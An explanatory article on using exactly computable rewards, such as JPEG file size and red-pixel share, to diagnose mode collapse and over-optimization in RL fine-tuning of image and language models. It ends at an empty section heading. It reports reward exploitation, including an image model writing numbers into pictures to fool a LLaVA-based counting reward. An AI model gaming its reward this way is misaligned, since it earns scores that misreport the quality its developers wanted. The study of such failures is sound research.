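# Simple, Fully Specified Rewards as Tests of How Reinforcement Learning Degrades Generative Models

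## What a known-target reward is and what it can isolate

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes a generative model after its main training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text or an image model learns from a large collection of captioned pictures. During fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more probable. Developers use this method to make chatbots more helpful and better at mathematics, and to make image generators produce pictures that people like.

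Reinforcement learning is also known to damage models. Text becomes repetitive, images drift towards a single style, and with enough training the outputs can turn into nonsense while the reward keeps rising. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. This network makes errors that nobody can locate in advance, so the cause of the damage is hard to diagnose. Some researchers have therefore used rewards that anyone can compute exactly, such as the size of an image file, the share of red pixels, the length of a response or the presence of a certain word. These rewards are useful as tests because they have no hidden errors, so whatever goes wrong under them must have another cause.

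### The parts of a training run

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs: it assigns some probability, usually tiny, to every text or image it could produce. The policy is the model under training, seen as such a distribution. The base model is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The policy starts as a copy of the base model and moves away from it. (For a model that responds to prompts there is one distribution per prompt. The formulas below leave the prompt out.)

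In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times in an environment that changes in response. The language-model version is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a setup in which the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and one reward scores it. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages, and the exact probability of the finished picture is intractable. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each stage of noise removal as a separate action whose probability is easy to compute.

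The optimizer is the whole procedure that changes the policy to raise the reward. Three algorithms are common in language-model work. REINFORCE samples outputs and pushes the probability of each one up or down in proportion to how far its reward is above or below a baseline, such as the average reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and clips its updates to keep the policy close to the version that generated the samples. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping but replaces the additional network with a comparison between each output's reward and the rewards of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt.

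Most of these set-ups include a brake. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs y. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the policy's divergence from the base model, so that training maximizes

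J(π) = (average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ base)

Here π is the policy and β is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the base model to increase the reward. Lambert notes that many developers who train models on checkable problems, such as mathematics, now turn off the KL penalty.

### Explicit rules and learned judgments

A known-target reward is computed by a simple, explicit rule, so the experimenter knows before training which outputs it favors most. A learned preference reward comes from a model trained to predict human judgments of quality. Black and colleagues used one of each kind on the same image model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their known-target reward was the file size of each image after JPEG compression, with the resolution fixed at 512 by 512 pixels. They found file size convenient because it is trivial to compute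 and because captions almost never mention it, so prompts can't request it. Their learned reward was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings that scores an image from its CLIP embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes the image's content).

Nobody can write down which images the aesthetics predictor would score highest. One has to search for images that score well, and some of those may do so by accident. Human labels are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two large RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Lambert lists several sources of error in RLHF: the reward model may be unable to fit the preferences, it may overfit its training examples, and the optimizer may train the policy poorly. An explicit rule eliminates the reward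 model's errors but not the optimizer's.

A fully specified reward can still be a poor description of what people want, because an exact rule can leave out nearly everything that matters about a picture.

### What training should produce

If the reward is the share of red pixels, the experimenter knows without running anything that the best-scoring output is a uniformly red rectangle. This is one sense of "known target", and it is enough for some purposes, but it does not determine what a correctly trained policy looks like. If the base model would almost never produce a red rectangle, a policy that often produces them incurs a large KL penalty, so the best policy may produce few of them.

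The fuller meaning concerns a whole distribution. For a given reward r, base model and β, exactly one distribution maximizes J. This is the target distribution, p:

p(y) = base(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The target probability of each output y is the base model's probability, base(y), multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), which grows exponentially with the reward r(y), and divided by a constant Z. Z is the sum of base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

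The proof takes a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a compact version. Write the objective out as sums:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / base(y) )

The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the second logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

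By the definition of p, the quantity in square brackets is Z · p(y). The factor Z does not depend on y and the policy's probabilities sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The term β · log Z does not depend on π. KL(π ‖ p) is never negative and is zero only when π and p are the same, so p is the unique maximum, and maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ p). Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence to the target because the policy is the first argument. It differs from KL(π ‖ base), the penalty in the objective, though both appear in the same papers and are called "the KL."

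Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and p as the posterior. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains that, by the last line of the proof, any policy π falls short of the best achievable J by exactly β · KL(π ‖ p). (That paper writes β for what is 1/β here, a common source of confusion.) This shortfall measures how badly the optimizer has done, separately from whether the objective was any good.

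In practice one knows p only up to the constant. The part above the fraction bar is easy to compute for any particular text, since a language model reports the probability of its own outputs. Z is a sum over more texts than anyone could enumerate. For many questions this does not matter, because Z cancels when one compares two outputs a and b:

log( p(a)/p(b) ) = log( base(a)/base(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

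*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) predicts when training should shift a model's preference from a common output to a rarer one with higher reward. In a small artificial problem, the common output had reward 0.75 and a base log-probability of about −4.05, while the rarer one had reward 1.0 and a base log-probability of about −5.95. The two should be equally likely under the optimal policy when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is about 0.132, and the rarer output should be preferred below that value. In the paper's results, the preference flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

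Knowing the target distribution does not require knowing the best output, or vice versa. The formula for p holds for every reward, including a neural network's, so with a learned preference reward one can still compute the relative target probability of any two given texts. But one doesn't know which of all possible texts the network scores highest. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that get a high score for no good reason, and that a policy can learn to exploit them. With image models, the best output is often obvious, as with the red rectangle, but base(y) may be impractical to compute. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise Hypernetworks* that, for generators that make an image in one step, the density involves determinants that require too much computation.

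To know the target exactly, an experimenter can also choose it first. For any distribution q, setting the reward to β · log( q(y)/base(y) ) makes q the target given by the formula. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this form in a model problem with two bell curves. The reward is positive for outputs that the base model produces less often than q does, and negative for outputs that it produces more often.

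### An example with red pixels

Suppose an image model produces only three kinds of picture, and the reward is the share of red pixels. Landscapes make up 60% of its output and are 20% red. Street scenes make up 30% and are 50% red. Close-ups of red flowers make up the remaining 10% and are 90% red.

At β = 1, the exponential factors are exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22, exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 and exp(0.9) ≈ 2.46. Multiplying each by its base probability gives 0.733, 0.495 and 0.246. These sum to Z ≈ 1.473, and dividing each by Z gives the target distribution. At β = 0.1, the exponents for the same rewards are 2, 5 and 9, and the factors are about 7.4, 148 and 8,103. Z is then about 859, of which the flowers contribute 810.

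| | Base model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes (reward 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Street scenes (reward 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Red flowers (reward 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Average reward | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| Effective number of kinds | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The last row is the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of spread, and would be 3 if all three kinds were equally common. It rises at β = 1 because the reward takes probability away from the dominant landscapes, making the correctly trained model slightly more varied than the base model. At β = 0.1 the correctly trained model produces flowers 94% of the time. The two columns use the same reward and base model and differ only in β.

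The ratio formula gives the values of β at which the most common type of picture changes. Street scenes overtake landscapes when β falls below 0.3/log 2, about 0.43, and flowers overtake street scenes when it falls below 0.4/log 3, about 0.36. In the narrow band between these values, the moderately red street scenes are the most common, a result one would not guess from the goal "train the model to make red images."

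Settings used in practice can be far more extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two outputs are equally likely under the base model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that output is about 10^43 times more probable than the other under the target.

The example also shows why Z is hard to estimate even with a known reward. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's outputs, so in principle one could estimate it from a batch of samples. But a batch of 20 images has a 12% chance of containing no flowers, and in that case the estimate at β = 0.1 is at most 148, while the true value is 859. With real images, the outputs that contribute most to Z can be much rarer than one in ten.

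### Three sources of damage

Someone who trains a model for redness and dislikes the result could have three quite different complaints.

The reward may omit something the experimenters wanted. For example, if they wanted red pictures that still matched the prompt but rewarded only the share of red pixels, the optimizer can maximize the reward perfectly and the outputs will still disappoint. With a learned preference reward, this problem is hard to separate from the reward model's errors, since one often cannot tell whether the model ignores prompts because raters did or because it learned badly. With an explicit rule, one can see what is missing by reading the rule.

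The target distribution may instead be too narrow. The reward can rank pictures correctly while the objective shifts too much probability to the higher-scoring ones. Korbak and colleagues consider pure reward maximization, with no KL penalty. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and one text really were the best, nobody would want a language model that generated only that text. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to this objective and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues show that even with the penalty, at the weak settings people commonly use, the target is often concentrated on one kind of answer, in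 which case better optimization would make the model less varied.

Collapse here means that the policy concentrates on a few outputs or one style and loses the variety the base model had. In some tasks this does little harm. Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation or summarization one might care only about the single best output, though they add that a full distribution still helps in measuring the model's uncertainty.

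Finally, the optimizer may fail to reach the target, because it takes a limited number of steps and learns only from samples of the policy's current output. If a chance run of flowers early in training makes landscapes very rare, the policy rarely, if ever, samples landscapes again and gets little information that would bring them back. The reverse KL divergence also penalizes such losses fairly mildly. At β = 1, a policy that drops landscapes entirely and keeps the other two kinds in the right proportion has a divergence of only 0.69 from the target, even though landscapes make up half of the target. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ π), would be infinite. The model may also be too limited to represent the target. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted distributions to a target with two peaks, a single bell curve fitted by reverse KL settled on one peak, while a flexible distribution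 recovered both.

Outputs alone don't show whether a policy is narrow because its target is narrow or because the optimizer failed. Suppose a policy produces only red flowers. At β = 0.1, its shortfall in J is 0.006, out of a possible 0.676. The policy is very close to what the objective specifies, so getting a different result requires raising β or changing the reward. At β = 1, the same policy has a shortfall of 1.79, and its J is far below that of the untouched base model. Here the objective specifies a varied mixture that the optimizer failed to produce, so the algorithm needs fixing. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish between specifying the wrong target and failing to approximate it. It is useful to further divide wrong targets into those with an incomplete reward and those with an overly narrow distribution, because the remedies differ. Making the reward more complete can still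 leave the target far too concentrated.

Calculating the shortfall requires Z, which is rarely available outside toy problems. Two optimizers can still be compared without Z if they trained on the same reward with the same base model and β. The unknown constant then cancels, so the difference in their J equals the difference in their shortfalls. This shows which optimizer came closer to the target, but not how far the better one remains from it.

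### Why noise can be a correct answer

When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for producing large JPEG files, it learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges to its pictures. This is an effective way to earn the reward, not a malfunction. JPEG saves space by exploiting regularities, such as smooth areas where neighboring pixels have similar colors, and by discarding fine variation that the eye barely notices. Random noise has no regularities to exploit and a lot of fine variation, so noisy images make some of the largest files at a fixed resolution.

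A KL penalty can keep noise out of the target distribution without lowering the noise's reward. Suppose the base model is a billion times less likely to produce a certain noisy image than a certain photograph, and the noisy image's reward is higher by 1. By the ratio formula, the noisy image is more probable than the photograph when β is below about 0.048. Above that value, a correctly trained policy is still more likely to produce the photograph. Whether noise is optimal under the full objective therefore depends on β, which the experimenter chooses.

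Calling the noise a failure requires a second standard, for example that the image should still look like the animal in the prompt. This standard may be obvious, but it is not part of the reward, so experimenters must measure it separately to report that the images got worse by that standard. Over-optimization also depends on a second standard, because it means that the trained reward keeps rising while the quality actually wanted falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model may score well on new examples too, but on the wrong measure. Experiments on learned rewards often make the second standard explicit by training the model on a proxy reward and measuring a separate gold reward, which the experimenters treat as the truth. Black and colleagues left over-optimization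 to future work.

### Measuring the damage

The average reward is the easiest quantity to report and shows whether the optimizer is making progress, but it is the least informative about damage to the model. With a known-target reward, the maximum is often known in advance, so a reader can see how much of the possible gain a run achieved.

KL divergence from the base model measures how much the policy has changed. Researchers estimate it by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for those outputs. A large value does not necessarily indicate harm. For red pixels at β = 0.1, the correct policy has a divergence of 2.00, and a policy stuck at 0.03 would be a failure. KL divergence is most useful for comparing two runs that have moved equally far from the base model.

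Output variety needs to be measured more carefully than it usually is. Entropy and the frequency of repeated phrases are common measures for text, but the variety they detect depends on the unit of comparison. A thousand images of random noise differ in almost every pixel, so a pixel-by-pixel measure would record an increase in variety, even though the images would all look the same to a person. A model can also give one fixed answer to each prompt and still look varied across a long list of prompts.

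Quality is judged separately, by something that played no part in training, such as human raters, another reward model, or a statistical comparison with real data. A common choice for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Lower is better. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) still uses file-size rewards as tests, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, and reports FID alongside the reward. However, the earlier methods in its comparison started from a base model with an FID of 29.90, while the new method started from one with an FID of 3.90, so the final scores are weak evidence of which method did more harm. Judging that requires each model's change in FID from its own starting point.

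## File size and pixel targets in image models

Black and colleagues designed DDPO to train an image model on any reward that a program can compute, and they tested it with two file-size rewards, one for small files and one for large files. Damage to the model was a side result of these tests. Later papers reused the two rewards to study how models lose variety. One of these papers also trained on a learned aesthetic score with the same optimizer, which allows a rough comparison between a reward with a known target and a learned one.

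### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Stable Diffusion, as Black and colleagues ran it, makes a picture in 50 stages. At each stage a network takes the current noisy picture, the prompt and the stage number, and predicts the average of the slightly cleaner picture that should follow. The sampler draws the next picture from a bell curve around this prediction, with a width fixed in advance. The probability of a finished picture is intractable because countless sequences of noisy pictures could lead to it, but the probability of a single stage takes one line:

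log π(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

Here xₜ is the noisy picture with t stages left, x₀ is the finished picture, c is the prompt, μ is the network's prediction, and σₜ is the width of the bell curve.

DDPO treats the 50 stages as 50 decisions. The situation before each decision consists of the prompt, the stage number and the current noisy picture, and the decision is the next picture. The reward is zero until the finished picture appears. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its stage probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the standard REINFORCE argument gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters:

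∇ (average reward) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

E is the average over pictures that the current model generates, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. By the bell-curve formula, raising log π moves the prediction μ towards the picture the sampler drew. In practice, DDPO first subtracts the prompt's running average from each reward and divides the result by the running standard deviation. The update therefore moves all 50 predictions towards the draws that produced a picture if its reward was above average, and away from them if it was below. Every stage gets the same credit, even if it had no effect on file size.

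This formula holds only for pictures from the current model, so it permits only one update per batch. A second version of DDPO makes four updates per batch. It multiplies each term by π(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / π_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c), the ratio of the stage's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that made the picture. Like PPO, it clips this ratio, using a range of 0.9999 to 1.0001.

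Neither version has a KL penalty, so the target distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture. Clipping limits how much the model can change in each round of training, but not how much it can change in total.

### Reward-weighted regression

The other method in the comparison, reward-weighted regression, stays closer to ordinary diffusion training. The model generates a batch of pictures, a program scores them, and the model trains on them with the usual denoising loss, weighted so that high-reward pictures count more. Black and colleagues tried two weightings. The first gives each picture a weight proportional to exp(τ · r), where r is the picture's reward and τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. The second discards the lowest-scoring 90% of pictures for each prompt and weights the rest equally.

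The method uses only finished images, whose exact probability nobody can compute. The denoising loss comes from a bound on that probability, so weighting the loss by reward is only an approximate way to raise the average reward. DDPO avoids this problem by using the probability of each denoising step, which it can compute exactly.

Researchers can run reward-weighted regression once, on images from the base model, or repeat it, generating new images each round. *DPOK* (2023), a paper concurrent with DDPO, uses the pretrained model to stabilize training and compares the one-round version with reinforcement learning on new samples. Collapse depends largely on whether training uses one round or many.

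### What the file-size rewards did to the pictures

File size is easy to compute and impossible to request in a prompt, and it lets researchers test an algorithm without interference from the faults of a reward model. Black and colleagues had a third kind of reward, in which the vision-language model LLaVA describes the picture and a program compares the description with the prompt. They left it out of their comparison of algorithms so that its behavior would not affect the result. Using file size also saves memory. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) lists three models that PPO-style training of a diffusion model usually keeps loaded: the policy, the base model and the reward model. Training on file size without a KL penalty needs only the policy.

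The base model was Stable Diffusion v1.4. The file-size prompts came from the names of all 398 animals in the ImageNet-1000 image collection, and the aesthetic prompts came from a list of 45 common animals. On all three rewards, both versions of DDPO reached higher reward than both versions of reward-weighted regression for the same number of scored pictures. The version of DDPO with four updates per batch did slightly better than the version with one. The two weightings of reward-weighted regression performed about equally.

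The methods also differed in how many pictures they generated per round. DDPO generated 256 and reward-weighted regression 10,000, so after 50,000 pictures DDPO had completed about 195 rounds and reward-weighted regression had completed five. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap in reward by running reward-weighted regression with smaller, more frequent rounds. This change improved its results up to a point and then made them worse, and it never matched the reward that DDPO eventually reached. The number of rounds therefore explains only part of the gap.

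The small-file reward removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained of the animal. With longer training under the large-file reward, the noise covered the pictures until nothing in them was recognizable. Training on the aesthetic score turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. The score rose for the 45 animals used in training, for 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

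The LLaVA reward, unlike a measurement of file size, could itself be wrong. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture, and LLaVA mistook the writing for the right number of animals. In one case, the model wrote "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

### Checkpoints chosen by hand

For each method's sample pictures, Black and colleagues selected by hand the last saved version of the model before it began to deteriorate. This choice doesn't affect the reward curves or the ranking of the algorithms. But the pictures show each method only at a point the researchers judged acceptable, so they can't show which method damages the model sooner or how much reward each had reached when the damage began. A method could lead the reward chart partly because it reaches ruined pictures faster. This is a real possibility with the large-file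 reward, since pure noise gets the highest scores.

A better comparison would plot the trained reward against a separate measure of quality over the whole run. Black and colleagues made this comparison once, using two learned rewards. They trained on ImageReward, a model of human judgments, and tracked the LAION aesthetic score. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. They did not make this comparison for file size.

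One kind of damage came from the training procedure alone, though someone who saw only the spoiled pictures could easily have blamed the reward. Stable Diffusion depends on classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a fixed factor. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, performance fell rapidly after the first round. They suspected that each update upset the balance between the two predictions, which spoiled the next batch of pictures and so the next round of training. Training the combined prediction solved the problem. In a test with reward-weighted regression, this fix made no difference after one round but was essential in later ones.

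### A second optimizer, and a bug

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original DDPO code for the aesthetic reward had a bug. The DDPO team provided corrected results, in which the score reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. The bug makes the original aesthetic curves unreliable, including DDPO's lead over reward-weighted regression on that reward. It does not affect the file-size results, which use different reward code.

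Clark and colleagues' own method, DRaFT, isn't reinforcement learning. It calculates how the reward would change with each pixel and traces this back through the denoising steps into the network, so the reward must be differentiable. Standard JPEG software isn't. Clark and colleagues therefore wrote a differentiable version of the compression algorithm and replaced the file-size reward with one for a small difference between the picture and its decompressed copy, at a fixed compression ratio of four to one.

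DRaFT changed the pictures in much the same way as DDPO. Training for compressibility gave uniform backgrounds and smooth foregrounds. The reversed reward added fine detail, and when training went too far, strong textures replaced the pictures' content and one octopus had more than eight arms. DDPO learns from randomly sampled images while DRaFT follows exact derivatives, so they have few sources of error in common. Both produced this damage from the same base model, which is good evidence that the reward was responsible.

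### Which reward destroys more variety

The aesthetic score is the obvious learned reward to compare with file size. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) ran all three rewards with the same version of DDPO. Their base model generates faces without prompts and was trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. They also tested two variants of their own method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), which is designed to preserve variety.

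The Vendi score measures variety by estimating the effective number of different pictures in a sample. Like the effective number of kinds in the red-pixel example, it is the exponential of an entropy, but it is calculated from the similarity between every pair of pictures instead of from fixed categories. The values in this table use the similarity between CLIP embeddings of 2,142 pictures per model.

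| | Base model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (higher is better) | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Variety after aesthetic training | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| File size (lower is better) | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| Variety after small-file training | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| File size (higher is better) | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| Variety after large-file training | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

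Under DDPO, the learned aesthetic reward collapsed the model far more than either file-size reward. The effective number of faces fell by 56% with the aesthetic reward and by 17% with the large-file reward, but rose by 26% with the small-file reward.

Measuring variety by the similarity between raw pixels ranks the rewards in the same order as measuring it with CLIP. The pixel-based score fell from 2.80 to 1.53 with the aesthetic reward and to 2.05 with the large-file reward, and rose to 6.51 with the small-file reward. The Inception score, a measure based on an image classifier, also gives this order. These checks are useful because the aesthetic predictor itself reads CLIP embeddings, so measuring variety with CLIP could exaggerate the loss.

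The increase under the small-file reward doesn't mean the model kept its original variety. The pictures became darker, and because the similarity measure ignores overall brightness, a few lit areas on a dark background can make two pictures count as very different. Barceló and colleagues consider a score close to the base model's best and warn that a higher one may come from pictures outside the base model's range.

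The three runs also did not go equally far, which weakens the comparison whatever measure is used. The team stopped training at points they judged stable, and there is no natural way to compare a gain of 0.44 on an aesthetic scale with a 69% reduction in file size. The aesthetic run also used a third of the file-size runs' learning rate, and 100 pictures per round instead of 150. Smaller steps would normally do less damage, which makes the 56% loss more striking, but the number of steps also matters.

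Even if the difference is real, errors in the learned reward may not be the cause. Black and colleagues describe the aesthetic predictor as linear in the CLIP embedding. If embeddings have a fixed length, as is usual, a linear score has a single best embedding, and maximizing the score draws every picture towards it. File size is much less specific, because any face on a plain dark background gives a small file. A fully specified reward with one best picture might collapse the model just as badly as the aesthetic score did.

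Clark and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic score. The pictures first improved and then became nearly identical. They tried to prevent this by randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units, but the model still collapsed. Adding a bonus for differences between images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

HRF is designed to preserve variety by changing the optimizer. Early denoising stages determine large features such as the shape of the face, and late stages add details such as skin texture. Barceló and colleagues generated faces with a DDPO-trained model and switched back to the base model partway through. Most of the difference from the base model's pictures came from the early stages. HRF therefore takes a clean picture, adds noise to an intermediate level, and trains only on the stages from there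 to the end. The HRF-D variant selects the starting stage automatically, favoring stages that raise the reward while keeping the result close to the original picture.

With the aesthetic reward, plain HRF achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain, so it had little opportunity to lose variety, and its result is less convincing than HRF-D's. HRF-D achieved 68% of the gain and kept 93% of the variety. With the large-file reward, HRF-D achieved a far higher reward than DDPO while its variety score stayed almost at the base level, though its pictures differed greatly from the original faces. DDPO's loss of variety was therefore at least partly avoidable with the same reward.

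### Why repeated weighting collapses

For reward-weighted regression, one can calculate what happens when training makes no mistakes at all. Suppose the base model produces picture x with probability base(x) and the loss counts this picture w(x) times. The effect on training is the same as if x had come up with a probability proportional to w(x) · base(x). A model that fits the weighted loss perfectly therefore learns the distribution

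q₁(x) = w(x) · base(x) / Z₁

where Z₁ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove what follows when training repeats this step. In the second round the pictures come from q₁ and the loss multiplies their probabilities by w(x) again, which gives w(x)² · base(x), up to a constant. After n rounds,

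qₙ(x) = w(x)ⁿ · base(x) / Zₙ

and for any two pictures a and b,

qₙ(a)/qₙ(b) = ( w(a)/w(b) )ⁿ · base(a)/base(b)

Small differences in weight compound quickly. Suppose picture a has a weight 10% higher than picture b but is a thousand times rarer in the base model. The two become equally common after about 73 rounds, and after 150 rounds a is about 1,600 times as common as b. In the limit, all the probability goes to the single picture with the highest weight, if there is one.

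With the usual weight w(x) = exp(τ · r(x)), the result is

qₙ(x) = base(x) · exp( n · τ · r(x) ) / Zₙ

This is the target distribution from the previous section with β = 1/(nτ), so each round has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty. In the red-pixel example with τ = 1, the first round gives the slightly more varied mixture at β = 1, and the tenth gives the mixture at β = 0.1, where 94% of pictures are red flowers. Continued training without a penalty is enough to cause collapse, even if the reward has no errors and the optimizer works correctly.

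Under this formula, stopping at a hand-picked checkpoint after n rounds amounts to choosing β, except that the experimenter chooses after seeing the pictures. Black and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that KL penalties may have the same effect as early stopping in practice. For idealized reward weighting, the two are exactly equivalent.

Real training departs from the formula because no model fits each round perfectly. The weighting that keeps the best tenth of the pictures provides a rough check. With perfect fitting, five rounds would leave only the best 1 in 100,000 of the base model's pictures for each prompt, yet this version still scored lower than DDPO. Imperfect learning probably held it back, which fits with the finding that very frequent rounds made results worse. DDPO doesn't reweight its pictures, so the formula doesn't describe the course of its training, but without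 a penalty its objective has the same end point. Barceló and colleagues observed this kind of collapse when they plotted 1,000 faces from each model. The faces from the DDPO model trained with the aesthetic reward clustered around the base model's highest-scoring face.

### A penalty on the distance pictures move

Fan and colleagues worked with flow-matching models, which include Stable Diffusion 3. A flow-matching model learns a velocity for every point and time, and random noise follows these velocities to form a picture. Only the initial noise is random, so DDPO has no stage probabilities to use. Calculating the probability of a finished picture, and therefore the KL divergence, takes a lot of computation.

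They replaced the KL penalty with one based on the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate this distance between two models, pair each picture from one with a picture from the other and average the squared differences between partners. The squared distance is the lowest average that any pairing can achieve. The best pairing is hard to find, but any pairing gives an upper bound, and a convenient one matches pictures that start from the same noise. Fan and colleagues prove that

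W₂² ≤ e^(2L) · ∫₀¹ E‖v(x, s) − v_base(x, s)‖² ds

where v is the trained model's velocity, v_base is the base model's, s is time and L limits how sharply v_base can change from one point to the next. The factor e^(2L) can be enormous, so the bound may say little about the actual distance. It does guarantee that when the velocities agree, the models generate the same pictures.

Their method, ORW-CFM-W2, adds the squared difference in velocity, multiplied by a constant α, to the reward-weighted loss. With u for the velocity that would lead to a particular picture x₁, the loss averages

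w(x₁) · ‖v − u‖² + α · ‖v − v_base‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best velocity at each point:

v = ( average of w · u + α · v_base ) / ( average of w + α )

The trained model mixes the direction favored by the reward with the base model's direction. The base model's direction has a share in every round, so repeated weighting can't remove it. This share depends on how large α is relative to the average weight, so the same α can be a strong penalty for one reward and a negligible one for another.

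The first test used handwritten digits. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. With α = 0, the model collapsed towards a single kind of image. The classifier is slightly more confident about some clear even digits than others, although a person would consider them all equally correct, and repeated weighting magnifies such differences. Raising α to 0.8 restored variety and reduced the reward only slightly.

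For the file-size test, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on CIFAR-10's small images and rewarded it for producing small JPEG files, varying α from 0 to 1. As α increased, the final reward fell and the model stayed closer to the base model. The penalty clearly works as a control, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because they estimated the distance between the models with the same upper bound that the loss penalizes, so a larger α would reduce the estimate almost by construction.

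The most informative numbers come from Stable Diffusion 3 trained with a learned reward, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The team also added the penalty to RAFT and ReFT, two earlier methods that train a model on its own scored pictures. Diversity is the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of the generated pictures. Before training with this reward, the model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78.

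| | CLIP score, no penalty | CLIP score, with penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The penalty increased both diversity and reward in all three methods. A penalty can't raise the maximum reward, so the unpenalized runs had not found the best pictures. They must have narrowed to mediocre pictures too early, leaving too little variety to find better ones. This is clearest in RAFT, which lost more than half its diversity while gaining only 0.61 in CLIP score. The formula for repeated weighting predicts collapse onto the best picture, but RAFT collapsed without getting near it, so the optimizer failed. The averages cover only 64 pictures per method, so the small differences are less reliable than the overall pattern.

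File size has remained a small-scale test. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) again used it on CIFAR-10. Work on large image models has moved towards other optimizers and learned rewards. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) lists reward-weighted fine-tuning as one line of research and describes group-relative methods, which adapt GRPO, as the more recent approach for large flow models.

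### Rewards on color and symmetry

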